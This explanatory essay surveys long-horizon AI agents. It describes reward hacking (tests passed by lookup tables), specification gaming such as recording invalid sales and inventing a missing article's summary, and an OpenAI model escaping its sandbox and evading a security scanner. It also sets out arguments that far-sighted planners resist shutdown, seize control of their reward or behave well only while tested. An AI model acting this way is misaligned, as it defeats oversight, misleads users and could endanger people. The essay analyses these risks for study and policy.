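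The figures are lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

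Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do, because tasks that a program can score are tidier than ordinary work. METR largely agrees that they are tidier. But part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably assume people who know it well. If a newcomer needs three times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as nine hours on METR's scale. The best agents seem to complete about half of well-specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer eleven hours or more, and about half of messier tasks that take an insider two to four hours.

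### Passing the tests without building the program

An agent working for that long can write more code than anyone will read, so developers rely on automatic tests to check whether the program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far those tests can mislead developers. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as its step budget allowed.

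The visible tests check features separately. For a database, one test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, checks the same features in combination, for example with one query that joins two tables and groups the result. These hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and for every task a reference program passes both sets. The measure of reward hacking is

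gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that passes every visible test but only 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, when a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it is a rough guide to any single run.

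In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler optimised only the proxy, writing 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers. Other programs are harder to classify because their features worked individually but didn't share data properly. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but an honest programmer could produce one too. Suppose each feature independently has a 90% chance of working when combined with others. A hidden test that combines three of them then passes about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the programmer has fixed every failure in the visible tests, the gap is 27 points without any attempt to cheat.

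Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Pan and colleagues' experiments with simulated drivers and epidemic planners had led people to expect the opposite, since several proxies became harmful only when the agents grew more capable. But if the gap partly measures failure to make the parts of a large program work together, it would naturally shrink as models improve.

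The two results are also compatible because the proxies relate differently to the true objectives. On the highway, stopping the car on the ramp scored higher than merging, so a driver that maximised the proxy had to give up the true objective. In SpecBench, a correct program and a fake one both get full marks on the visible tests, so a model that can write the real program can pass without cheating. A weaker model may be able to pass only by taking shortcuts.

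Letting the same model work longer did not have the same effect as using a more capable one. Zhao and colleagues let the agents revise their programs repeatedly under three search strategies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had an average gap of 43 to 48 points under all three. The typical gap never disappeared as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had its largest gap under a strategy that always kept the version with the best visible score. Each round of revision can add a patch for one failing test without improving the program's design, and a strategy that selects on the visible score will keep the patch.

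### When honest work cannot earn the top score

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied situations more like the highway, where doing the job properly scores lower. They counted an action as specification gaming if developers or users would not have intended it and it scored highly. Their eight settings were:

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
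|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problem | Satisfying every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problem | The same, with a harder problem |
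| Multiple-choice question | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it scores well |
| Choice of action | Choosing a harmful action that brings a high reward |

The sales setting simulates a small business on the last day of the quarter. The agent reads its email and records confirmed sales, but the valid ones don't add up to the quota. It can make up the difference by claiming a colleague's sale, selling a product the company has withdrawn or accepting too large a discount. Sales was among the three settings with the most gaming on average. The agent's instructions included both the proxy (the quota) and the constraint (record valid sales), and the models that cheated met the quota by recording invalid sales.

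In the data entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the program that would score its answers, and found that it checked only their format. The model then wrote a summary anyway. This doesn't look like confusion, since the model had identified the problem and could have reported it.

Every frontier model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. The customer service rate is the percentage of hostile customers from whom the agent withholds the link minus the percentage of friendly ones, with negative results set to zero. An agent that withholds it from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones scores 20%. Chance variation can therefore only raise the score of an agent that treats both groups alike. The email score is slightly inflated in the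 same way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to score a model's answers. For the study's main result, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with a model before this training and a version trained from it. The trained version gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rise of 170% would take a model from gaming in, say, 10% of runs to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

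The pattern is what one would expect if the models had learned during training to satisfy the checker. However, some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. One pair also combined reinforcement learning with another kind of training, though it showed the smallest increase.

More time to reason raised the rate of gaming slightly. All the models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error in three of six cases, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. Longer reasoning seems to help a model find the exploit in some cases and reconsider it in others.

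Two changes to the prompt substantially reduced gaming, but neither eliminated it. One gave the model a way to decline a task it couldn't complete, and the other explicitly told it not to exploit a particular feature of the setting. If the models had merely misunderstood what people wanted, the explicit prohibition should have stopped the gaming, so the remaining cases point to a learned tendency or a failure to keep the prohibition in mind. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

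Together with SpecBench, these results suggest that greater ability generally helps when honest work can earn full marks, but may do harm otherwise. The evidence for harm is weaker, because reasoning training changes a model's habits as well as its ability.

### A model that did not give up

Tests like these are short, and the experimenters know where to look for cheating. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During the trial, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

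In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, and it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox before it published the result. Earlier models had also tried to submit publicly, but they gave up when the sandbox blocked them.

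OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but that could not undo its influence because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

Conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. Forgetting the user's instruction wouldn't fully explain it either, because the barrier was still there as a reminder. The model was also more persistent than earlier ones. If each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after 5 attempts gets through about 5% of the time, which makes the restriction look safe, but a model that makes 300 attempts gets through the same restriction about 95% of the time.

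In another case, which is easier to diagnose, a model had to solve a problem that other systems had solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the system running the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the model's attempt, it found a way around the scanner and stated, in both its reasoning and its messages to the user, that this was its intent. The model was pursuing a successful submission, which is a proxy for solving the problem. Its steps were coherent, and it had plainly not forgotten the restriction.

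OpenAI's safeguards had checked actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But a series of individually acceptable steps can have a result that nobody would approve. As with the robot that is allowed to miss ten parcels a month, a check that covers only the current step can't enforce a rule about the whole run. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user.

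Forgetting did play a part in the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within them for longer. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of losing track of a constraint at each step, it has about a 90% chance of still remembering the constraint after 100 steps, but only a 37% chance after 1,000. The constraint therefore loses force at the same rate as a reward discounted with γ = 0.999. Unlike with a discounted reward, someone can restore the constraint to full strength by restating it every 100 steps.

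To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started logging into other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to log into machines that belonged to other employees. In another, its commands had stopped responding, and it tried to shut down every process it could. Neither action seems to serve any particular goal, but actions like these can still do a lot of damage when a model has wide permissions.

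OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because OpenAI gave no counts, chose the cases itself, and developed the safeguards in response to the same incidents. Its replays also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly.

### Agents that judge their own progress

Some long runs fail even though the agent breaks no rules, because it can't tell whether its work is helping. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a product and decide whether to keep each change. Simulated users, which the agent could not see or influence, provided the actual measure of success. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them.

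An agent that approves every change loses earlier gains as well as failing to make new ones. Suppose a product's score starts at 0 and four successive changes would alter it by +3, −2, +1 and −4. Accepting all four raises the score to 3 but leaves it at −2, while accepting only the helpful ones raises it to 4. In Park and Choi's experiment, the self-approving agent reached a good version and then made it 19% worse by accepting later changes.

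A separate and stricter judge did not solve the problem. It could read the whole product, each change and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When Park and Choi switched to a task whose success anyone could verify by reading the finished work, the same judge accepted no changes that made things worse. So the judge was competent enough, but on the original task nothing it could read contained the information it needed.

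The average score was 110 when the agent was told only whether the simulated users' results had passed, almost as high as the 113 when it was shown the measurements. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes rather than from teaching the agent to make better ones. This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, and simulated users are only a proxy for real ones. But it illustrates a failure that a better-worded instruction would not prevent. The agent may have had the right objective all along but no way to see how well it was doing. The warehouse owner has the same difficulty when worn parts take a year to fail.

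### A wrong aim or no steady aim

Repeating a task can show how much of an agent's error is consistent. Suppose an agent should order 100 boxes each week. One agent always orders 80. Another orders 80 in half of its runs and 120 in the other half. Both are always wrong by 20, so their average squared error is 400, but it has a different source. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

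Bias is the distance between the agent's average and the target, and variance is how widely its runs scatter around that average. The error of the agent that always orders 80 is all bias (400 + 0), while the other agent's error is all variance (0 + 400). An agent that steadily pursues a wrong objective produces bias, and an incoherent agent produces variance.

One might expect long-running agents to fail mostly through variance, behaving inconsistently and only rarely pursuing the wrong goal relentlessly. An agent can misread something at every step, and it may gradually wander from its original instruction, which researchers call goal drift.

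That expectation does not follow if errors simply add up. If an agent makes the same small error at every step, its total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps. With a steady error of 0.1 per step and random errors of about 1 per step, both totals are about 10 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the steady error totals 1,000 and the random error about 100. Inconsistency would dominate long tasks only if early mistakes caused later ones. That is plausible for language-model agents, which reread their own earlier output at each step. For example, an agent that misremembers an instruction early on may spend a day working from the wrong version.

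METR's repeated runs provide some evidence of how consistent agents are. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It put the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on the task than on luck.

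That counts against these agents failing mostly at random, but the evidence is limited. An agent can fail six times in six different ways, and three hours is short compared with the runs of OpenAI's long-running model. Consistent failure doesn't imply a wrong goal either, since an agent that can't do a task will also fail every time.

Developers can reduce random errors by running several copies of an agent and comparing their work. If three copies each go wrong independently in 10% of cases, at least two go wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if all three have learned to satisfy the same faulty test, they will agree on the wrong answer, and comparing them will make it look more trustworthy. Comparison also helps much less if the copies can communicate, because one copy's mistake can spread to the rest.

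## Why far-sighted planners may seek survival and resources

The long-running model in OpenAI's trial got around a sandbox because the sandbox kept it from publishing a result. Shutdown can also keep a planner from finishing almost any task, so a planner that gives weight to the distant future might try to avoid shutdown even if its objective doesn't include survival.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 paper. Certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of terminal goals, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. For survival, the argument goes like this:

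1. The planner's objective counts outcomes far in the future.
2. Most objectives of this kind are easier to achieve with more options open.
3. Shutdown closes nearly all of the planner's options.
4. The planner will therefore tend to avoid shutdown if it can.

The first step excludes a chess program whose objective ends with the game, since nothing that happens afterwards affects its score. The third depends on what the objective counts. A robot that earns points only for its own deliveries earns nothing after shutdown. If it instead earns points for every parcel the warehouse delivers, and a better robot would replace it, shutdown may be the best outcome available. The last step also requires the planner to know about the off switch and be able to affect it.

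The argument for resources is similar and depends just as much on patience. Suppose a planner earns 1 point per step, but could spend 50 steps earning nothing to acquire equipment that doubles its rate forever. With a discount factor γ, this is worthwhile if 2 × γ⁵⁰ is more than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.986.

### An off switch and a junction

Suppose a planner can either enter a permanent off state or go to a junction, where it must choose one of three other states and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The off state has a reward too, because an objective can rank a world in which the planner is off above or below the alternatives.

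Write O for the reward per step in the off state, J for the reward at the junction and M for the highest of the three rewards beyond it. After multiplying both returns by 1 − γ, we find that the planner avoids the off state if

(1 − γ)J + γM > O

At γ = 0, the planner compares only the rewards of J and the off state, O. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the planner avoids O half the time. With γ near 1, it compares O's reward with the highest of three others. O has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward of the four, so the planner avoids it three quarters of the time.

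If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the planner avoids the off state with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. More options make avoidance more likely, but only for a patient planner. With 99 permanent states beyond the junction, a planner with γ near 1 avoids the off state 99% of the time, while one with γ = 0 avoids it half the time.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

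Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They study optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the value of the state under the best policy, R(s) is the reward in the state itself, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer do anything about it. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4. Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which need not involve power over anybody.

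Turner and colleagues prove that certain actions are optimal for "most reward functions". They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action does better for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. "Most" therefore doesn't mean most of the reward functions that engineers would write. Suppose the four permanent states in the illustration are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and γ is near 1. The off state gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible arrangements, so the other 18, or three quarters, favour avoiding it.

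One of their theorems holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but few environments meet its conditions. The main condition is that the options after one action must contain a copy of the options after the other, identical except for the names of the states. The illustration doesn't meet this condition, because the planner reaches the three permanent states one step later than it would reach the off state. If the planner could also stay at the junction forever, the condition would hold, since staying there would be a copy of staying off.

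The paper's result about shutdown applies much more widely, but only to planners that maximise long-run average reward, which it treats as the case γ = 1. For such a planner, only where it ends up matters. If it could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it best to settle in a different one. The planner can never leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

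Turner and colleagues leave connecting this result to discount factors just below 1 to later work. They conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove anything about resources. Even in their framework, seeking power isn't always optimal. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power is a detour and is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

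### Are these planners anything like real ones?

Trained systems rarely have optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise because reinforcement learning is meant to bring policies closer to the optimum. Having more options helps only an agent that can use them. In another of their examples, one state leads to three outcomes, but reaching two of these requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't found those actions benefits more from a state with two outcomes it can easily reach. The objection that trained systems aren't optimal is therefore stronger for today's agents than for much more capable ones.

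A more serious objection is that nobody chooses a planner's goals at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) describes a person who can help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the possible actions, most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, yet the person is hardly more likely to commit one.

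This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. But the argument for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on random goals. If designers deliberately give a robot a point for each parcel it delivers, the robot has a reason to avoid being shut down.

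Thorstad also shows how much the counting depends on the way a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the junction still leads to three other states, a patient planner with random rewards will enter Dreamland three quarters of the time. Thorstad argues that either engineers can solve the problem by building a large enough Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will treat all of Dreamland's states much like a single off state, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

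The second possibility seems right. The parcel robot would earn nothing in any of the nine states, so Dreamland would not attract it. This doesn't affect the direct argument about the robot's objective, but it undermines the claim that almost any goal would normally lead a planner to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also describes the theorems as showing that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown at every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues derive this only for long-run average reward, so a short-sighted planner may have no such tendency.

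### From keeping options open to taking control

A planner that avoids shutdown may still be harmless. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. An argument about human extinction or permanent disempowerment needs the third claim, that these agents would pursue power far enough to cause such a catastrophe.

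Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might similarly value staying switched on but be unwilling to harm people for it. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

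The bank example works because Thorstad cares about other people. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a planner gives up whatever its objective omits, even for a small gain. The risk from a capable system therefore depends largely on how badly its goals are likely to differ from what people want.

Thorstad thinks a dramatic difference is unlikely in systems that understand instructions well. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also points out that the agents known to have learned the wrong goal, such as the one that collected surplus keys, are often very simple.

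GPT-4o's answer is evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan described to it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a long job. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised that an article was missing and wrote a summary of it anyway. This is far less serious than disempowering people, but it shows that a model can understand a task and still not do it as intended.

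### Why an agent might secure its own reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes a narrower argument that doesn't rely on counting reward functions. It is about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and which prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen discussed this definition in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy.

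The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long period. Cohen and colleagues argue that when people might withhold the reward, such a system has a strong incentive to remove their control over it if it gets the opportunity.

The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, and after each step there is a 0.1% chance that its operators cut off the reward for good. Continuing to work is then worth

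1 / (1 − 0.999γ)

At γ = 0.9, continuing to work is worth about 9.9 points. Removing the risk would raise this to only 10, so it isn't worth even one step without reward. At γ = 0.9999, continuing to work is worth about 909 points. If the agent could spend 100 steps without reward to take control of its reward, and then collect it without risk, that plan would be worth about 8,960 points. It would be worthwhile even with only an 11% chance of success and immediate shutdown on failure. The reward per step is the same in both cases, but the agent has a strong reason to take control only at the higher γ.

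In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind an earlier version of the argument, which he developed with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with how it receives reward would bring more reward, and it can test this without giving up much. Finally, some course of action available to it would succeed in taking control.

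Cohen argues that such an agent would keep working to protect its reward after securing it. The chance of something interrupting the reward never falls to zero, and the agent could always lower it a little further by using more energy. This gives the agent a reason to acquire resources without limit, which Cohen thinks would probably cause human extinction as a side effect.

The conclusion is plausible if the assumptions hold, and Cohen says that they do not describe every possible agent. For current systems, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, since a trained system may pursue something else. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, because an agent with a different long-term goal might also achieve more of it without human interference. Whether current training produces long-term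 goals of any kind is a separate question.

### Why tests might not reveal the problem

CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, summarises the paper in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) and describes a difficulty with testing an agent before release. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers seem to have to give it an opportunity to do so, and a sufficiently capable system might succeed.

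An alternative is to test the agent with a fake opportunity, such as a simulated computer network that it believes is real. Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognises the test. An agent that recognises it and wants to be deployed, for whatever reason, has an incentive to behave well until deployment. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that could not recognise them would provide no evidence about agents that could.

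This may be too pessimistic, since tests can still find dangerous tendencies in less capable systems and show which training methods produce them. But a clean result becomes less informative as systems get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the long-running model's behaviour, though OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model was hiding it.

### A proposal to forbid the most capable planners

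Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. Since nobody can safely measure whether an unbuilt agent would escape control, regulators would have to estimate which resources might produce dangerous capabilities. In the interview, Cohen suggests limiting the computation used in training, though he admits this is crude. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and relax the rules as researchers learned to make long-term planners safe.

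The definition is the hardest part to apply. A program that schedules a warehouse's maintenance over five years is designed to prefer plans that serve a long-term goal, so only its limited capability keeps it outside the ban. A language-model agent might work for days without any long-term objective, or might have acquired one that nobody designed. A regulator couldn't use the discount factor to determine whether an agent meets the definition either, because Pitis proved that a suitable reward function can make the best long-term policy optimal at any γ below 1, including 0.

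Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary around the dangerous ones. He also says that some long-term planners would in theory be enormously beneficial. He argues for acting anyway, because waiting for a precise boundary is too dangerous if a mistake could be irreversible. Thorstad argues that policies based on existential risk need a correspondingly strong argument, and finds the leading arguments about power-seeking too weak. They disagree partly about whether the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to build such agents or on those who want to stop them.

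Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares the concern about long-term planners but objects to measuring them by training computation. An agent can gain much of its planning ability after training, by searching through many possible plans before it acts. Regulators can't easily limit the computation used for this search either, because several agents may work in parallel, one may reuse another's stored results, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear point at which training ends.

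Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators might allow 100, and so on. People can observe a sequence of actions, unlike an objective. However, the limit depends on what counts as one action, since an agent can write a long program and run it with a single command. Dividing a job into short stretches also doesn't remove a long-term goal if the agent keeps that goal from one stretch to the next.

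No law appears to have adopted the ban. According to Osogami, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, including technical documentation, but may still build them. The threshold does not depend on how far ahead a model plans. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training Meta's language model Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by this estimate, which is above the threshold.

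President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later repealed, also used training computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers responsible for preventing disasters such as mass casualties or very costly cyberattacks. Cohen said at the time that the bill wasn't really about losing control of AI.

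## Whether systems trained on short tasks acquire long-term goals

A planner has reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources only if its objective counts outcomes far in the future. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, then to write answers that score well, and then to finish jobs that take an agent minutes, hours or perhaps days, but not years. Researchers disagree about whether such training can produce objectives that extend much further into the future than the training tasks do.

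### What it would mean to have a long-term goal

A chatbot asked for a ten-year plan for a warehouse will write one. This shows that it has learned how people plan, but not that it has a goal for the warehouse in year ten. People reward a good plan when they read it, so an objective that extends only to the end of the reply is enough to explain why the chatbot writes one.

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman say that a system has a goal if pursuing it, subject to other aims and constraints, is the simplest explanation of the system's past actions. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning that spans long periods and involves many other agents, on the scale of a world takeover. Winning a chess game and choosing stocks for next week's return are short-term goals, while maximising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one.

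This definition combines how far ahead a goal reaches with how hard it is to achieve. A narrower test is whether a system will accept a worse result now for a gain later. Suppose an agent can finish a one-week job with 10 points, or finish it with 9 points and leave behind something that will produce b points after the week ends. If its objective gives those later points a weight of w, it accepts the lower score when w × b is more than 1. An agent whose objective stops at the end of the week has w = 0, so it never does. Repeatedly accepting lower scores in this way, without being asked to, would be evidence of a long-term goal.

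### The case for short horizons

Barak and Edelman accept that somebody might build a powerful system with long-term goals, but they doubt that only such systems will be powerful. If systems with short-term goals are nearly as useful, a hostile long-term planner would have to compete with people who use short-term systems to write software, find security holes and check plans.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that skill helps less as the horizon grows, as in weather forecasting. If errors in measuring the atmosphere double every day, a forecaster who measures 1,000 times more precisely gains about ten days of useful forecasts (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and one who measures a million times more precisely gains only about 20. They expect companies and countries to be similarly unpredictable, so they think an AI engineer would have a larger advantage over people than an AI chief executive would.

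They also doubt that a company would trust an AI chief executive. An AI adviser can justify selling a product at a loss by pointing to a measurable goal, such as gaining market share. But if a strategy takes years to produce results, and the AI can explain it only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, the board would have to follow it blindly.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became chief executives or politicians had lower cognitive scores than men in professions such as medicine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied at length and considered this the essay's weakest point. He argued that companies choose chief executives imperfectly, that experience matters a great deal, and that high pay suggests ability is valuable. The scores are therefore weak evidence that much greater ability would be useless.

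Barak and Edelman argue that sparse rewards become less useful as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system would get through 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it is connected to the short-term score.

Barak and Edelman give the example of a system trained to write software that passes tests. Suppose people later let it write the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, which would get a low score for that task but let it earn high scores afterwards. They expect it not to do this, because training rewarded it for each task separately.

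They make the same point about GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. If a text repeats "blah" often enough, the next "blah" becomes easy to predict. Suppose each ordinary word adds 2 points of prediction error, while each of the first ten "blah"s adds 8 and later ones add almost nothing. Over 100 words, the error would total 200 points for ordinary text and about 80 for repetition. A system that minimised its total error would therefore fill the page with "blah". GPT-3 didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

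The example fits current training less well. Reinforcement learning often scores a complete answer or task, so early steps get credit for what they make possible later. Barak and Edelman wrote when this kind of training had achieved little outside games. Developers have since made it work on much longer tasks, partly because a model already trained on text succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

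Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, allows for this progress. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he predicted that developers might apply reinforcement learning over a week, or a month at most. He agrees that it would be easy to accidentally teach a system to deceive people. But he expects the system would learn to get whatever reward it could within the week, which is very different from wanting to take over the world.

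The difference matters for an agent whose operators might cut off its reward, as in Cohen's argument. If the risk of a cutoff is 0.1% an hour and its objective covers one week, the agent would give up at most 13 hours of reward to remove that risk. If its objective covers a year, it would give up more than ten months of reward. The system Shah expects would therefore have little reason to take control unless it could do so quickly.

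Shah considers it plausible that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, because he knows of no argument that rules this out. But he doesn't think we should expect it by default.

### How a long-term goal might arise anyway

Christiano agreed with much of Barak and Edelman's essay, including the value of building systems for narrow, short-term tasks. However, he thought they had considered only one route to long-term goals, in which developers deliberately train systems to have them because they want long-term planning, and he described two others.

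The first begins with an AI that writes software for a business. The owner can judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, but it also rewards code that hides errors, alters the logs or discourages complaints. If the owner discovers this weeks later, the obvious response is to add those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do.

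The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the owner will eventually discover. In the second case, it has to care about what happens weeks after each task, although the owner only wanted good code. Correcting faults discovered even later would extend its horizon further.

Selection can have the same effect. In Christiano's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper when they can, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well to avoid being caught. Suppose a company starts with 100 such systems, and each monthly audit removes half of the remaining tamperers. After five audits, about three tamperers and all five long-term planners are left. But the audits would also have kept those five if they had simply been honest, so this process favours long-term goals only if some systems already have them.

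One participant in the discussion objected that much of the harm from tampering would fall on the businesses using such systems, as it does with a dishonest employee, so they would want a real solution. Another thought that most of the harm would fall on society, and that businesses would choose whatever training made the visible problem go away. Christiano expected some harm to businesses, but thought they could quickly train away any fault common enough to hurt profits without fixing its cause. As a wild guess, he gave a 40% chance that tampering with short-term measurements would become a significant problem if training methods stayed roughly the same. He was not estimating how often long-term goals would result.

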